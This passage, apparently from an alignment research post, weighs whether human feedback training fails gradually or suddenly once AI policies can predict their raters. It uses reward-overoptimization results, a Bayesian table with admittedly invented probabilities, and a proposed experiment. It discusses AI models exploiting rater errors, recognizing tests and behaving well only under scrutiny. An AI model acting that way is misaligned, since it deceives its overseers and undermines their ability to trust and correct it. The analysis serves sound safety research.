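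That trend is smooth, so developers might be able to use it to forecast how well the next model will recognize a test. It doesn't show that behavior will also change smoothly, since in the switching model a steady rise in prediction produces a jump in deception. The classifiers also detect information inside a model whether or not the model uses it. And recognizing a test is different from predicting which mistakes a rater will make, although a policy that behaved well only under scrutiny would need to recognize tests.

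### How far the curves favor either view

Gao and colleagues considered the models behind the original curves too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy actively manipulates its reward. They left experiments on it to future work and advised "caution when using these results for extrapolation". For the threshold claim, this warning matters more than how well their formulas fit.

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much the curves should change anyone's mind. Call one hypothesis gradual, meaning that quality will keep falling in small steps as models become more capable. Call the other threshold, meaning that it will fall suddenly once they can predict their raters well. For any observation $E$,

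$$\frac{P(\text{gradual} \mid E)}{P(\text{threshold} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{gradual})}{P(\text{threshold})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{gradual})}{P(E \mid \text{threshold})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. An observation is informative only if this ratio is far from one. The probabilities in the table are invented, but most reasonable changes to them should leave the observations in the same order.

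| Observation | Probability if gradual | Probability if threshold | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curves from policies that can't predict their raters | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Quality falls in small steps across model sizes as rater models go from poor to accurate | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| Quality holds up across model sizes, then collapses once rater models are accurate | 5% | 60% | 0.08 |

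Someone who gives gradual failure a 50% chance should raise that to 51% after seeing the first result. The threshold hypothesis predicts failure only above a certain level of capability, so smooth curves below that level are almost exactly what it predicts.

Ten replications would together raise the probability to 63% if they were independent. They raise it by less because they are far from independent. Nearly all of them used weak policies and a model as the judge, so if a threshold exists above the range they cover, all of them would miss it.

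The policy-size result is a little more informative. If models learned rater errors a little at a time, as Doomimir says, we might expect the 6-billion-parameter policy to exploit its reward somewhat more than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, and it didn't. This counts slightly against his gradual story, but it hardly helps Simplicia against the sharp version of the claim, since two policies below a sudden threshold would also show no difference. Even the slight evidence against Doomimir is a stretch, because the errors in the experiment were a reward model's and not people's.

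An experiment with a ratio far from one would need human raters, questions with known answers and policies of several sizes. Before training, researchers could directly measure each policy's model of the raters by showing it wrong answers and asking which ones the raters would accept. They could then train every policy on the ratings and record how often raters accepted its wrong answers. If that share rose steadily with the accuracy of the rater model, the gradual view would gain considerable support. The switching model produces this pattern for a policy under a strong KL penalty. The threshold view would gain similar support if the share stayed flat until the rater model was very accurate and then rose sharply, as it does in the switching model for a pure reward maximizer.

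Some optimists instead point out that feedback has kept working in each new generation of chat models. Every generation that passes without a collapse makes it less likely that feedback fails at a low capability threshold. The threshold's location matters because if feedback keeps working somewhat beyond human ability, developers could use well-behaved models of about that level to help align the next ones. But a policy that predicted its raters accurately would also look well behaved to them, so we would expect satisfied users whether feedback was still working or had already failed.
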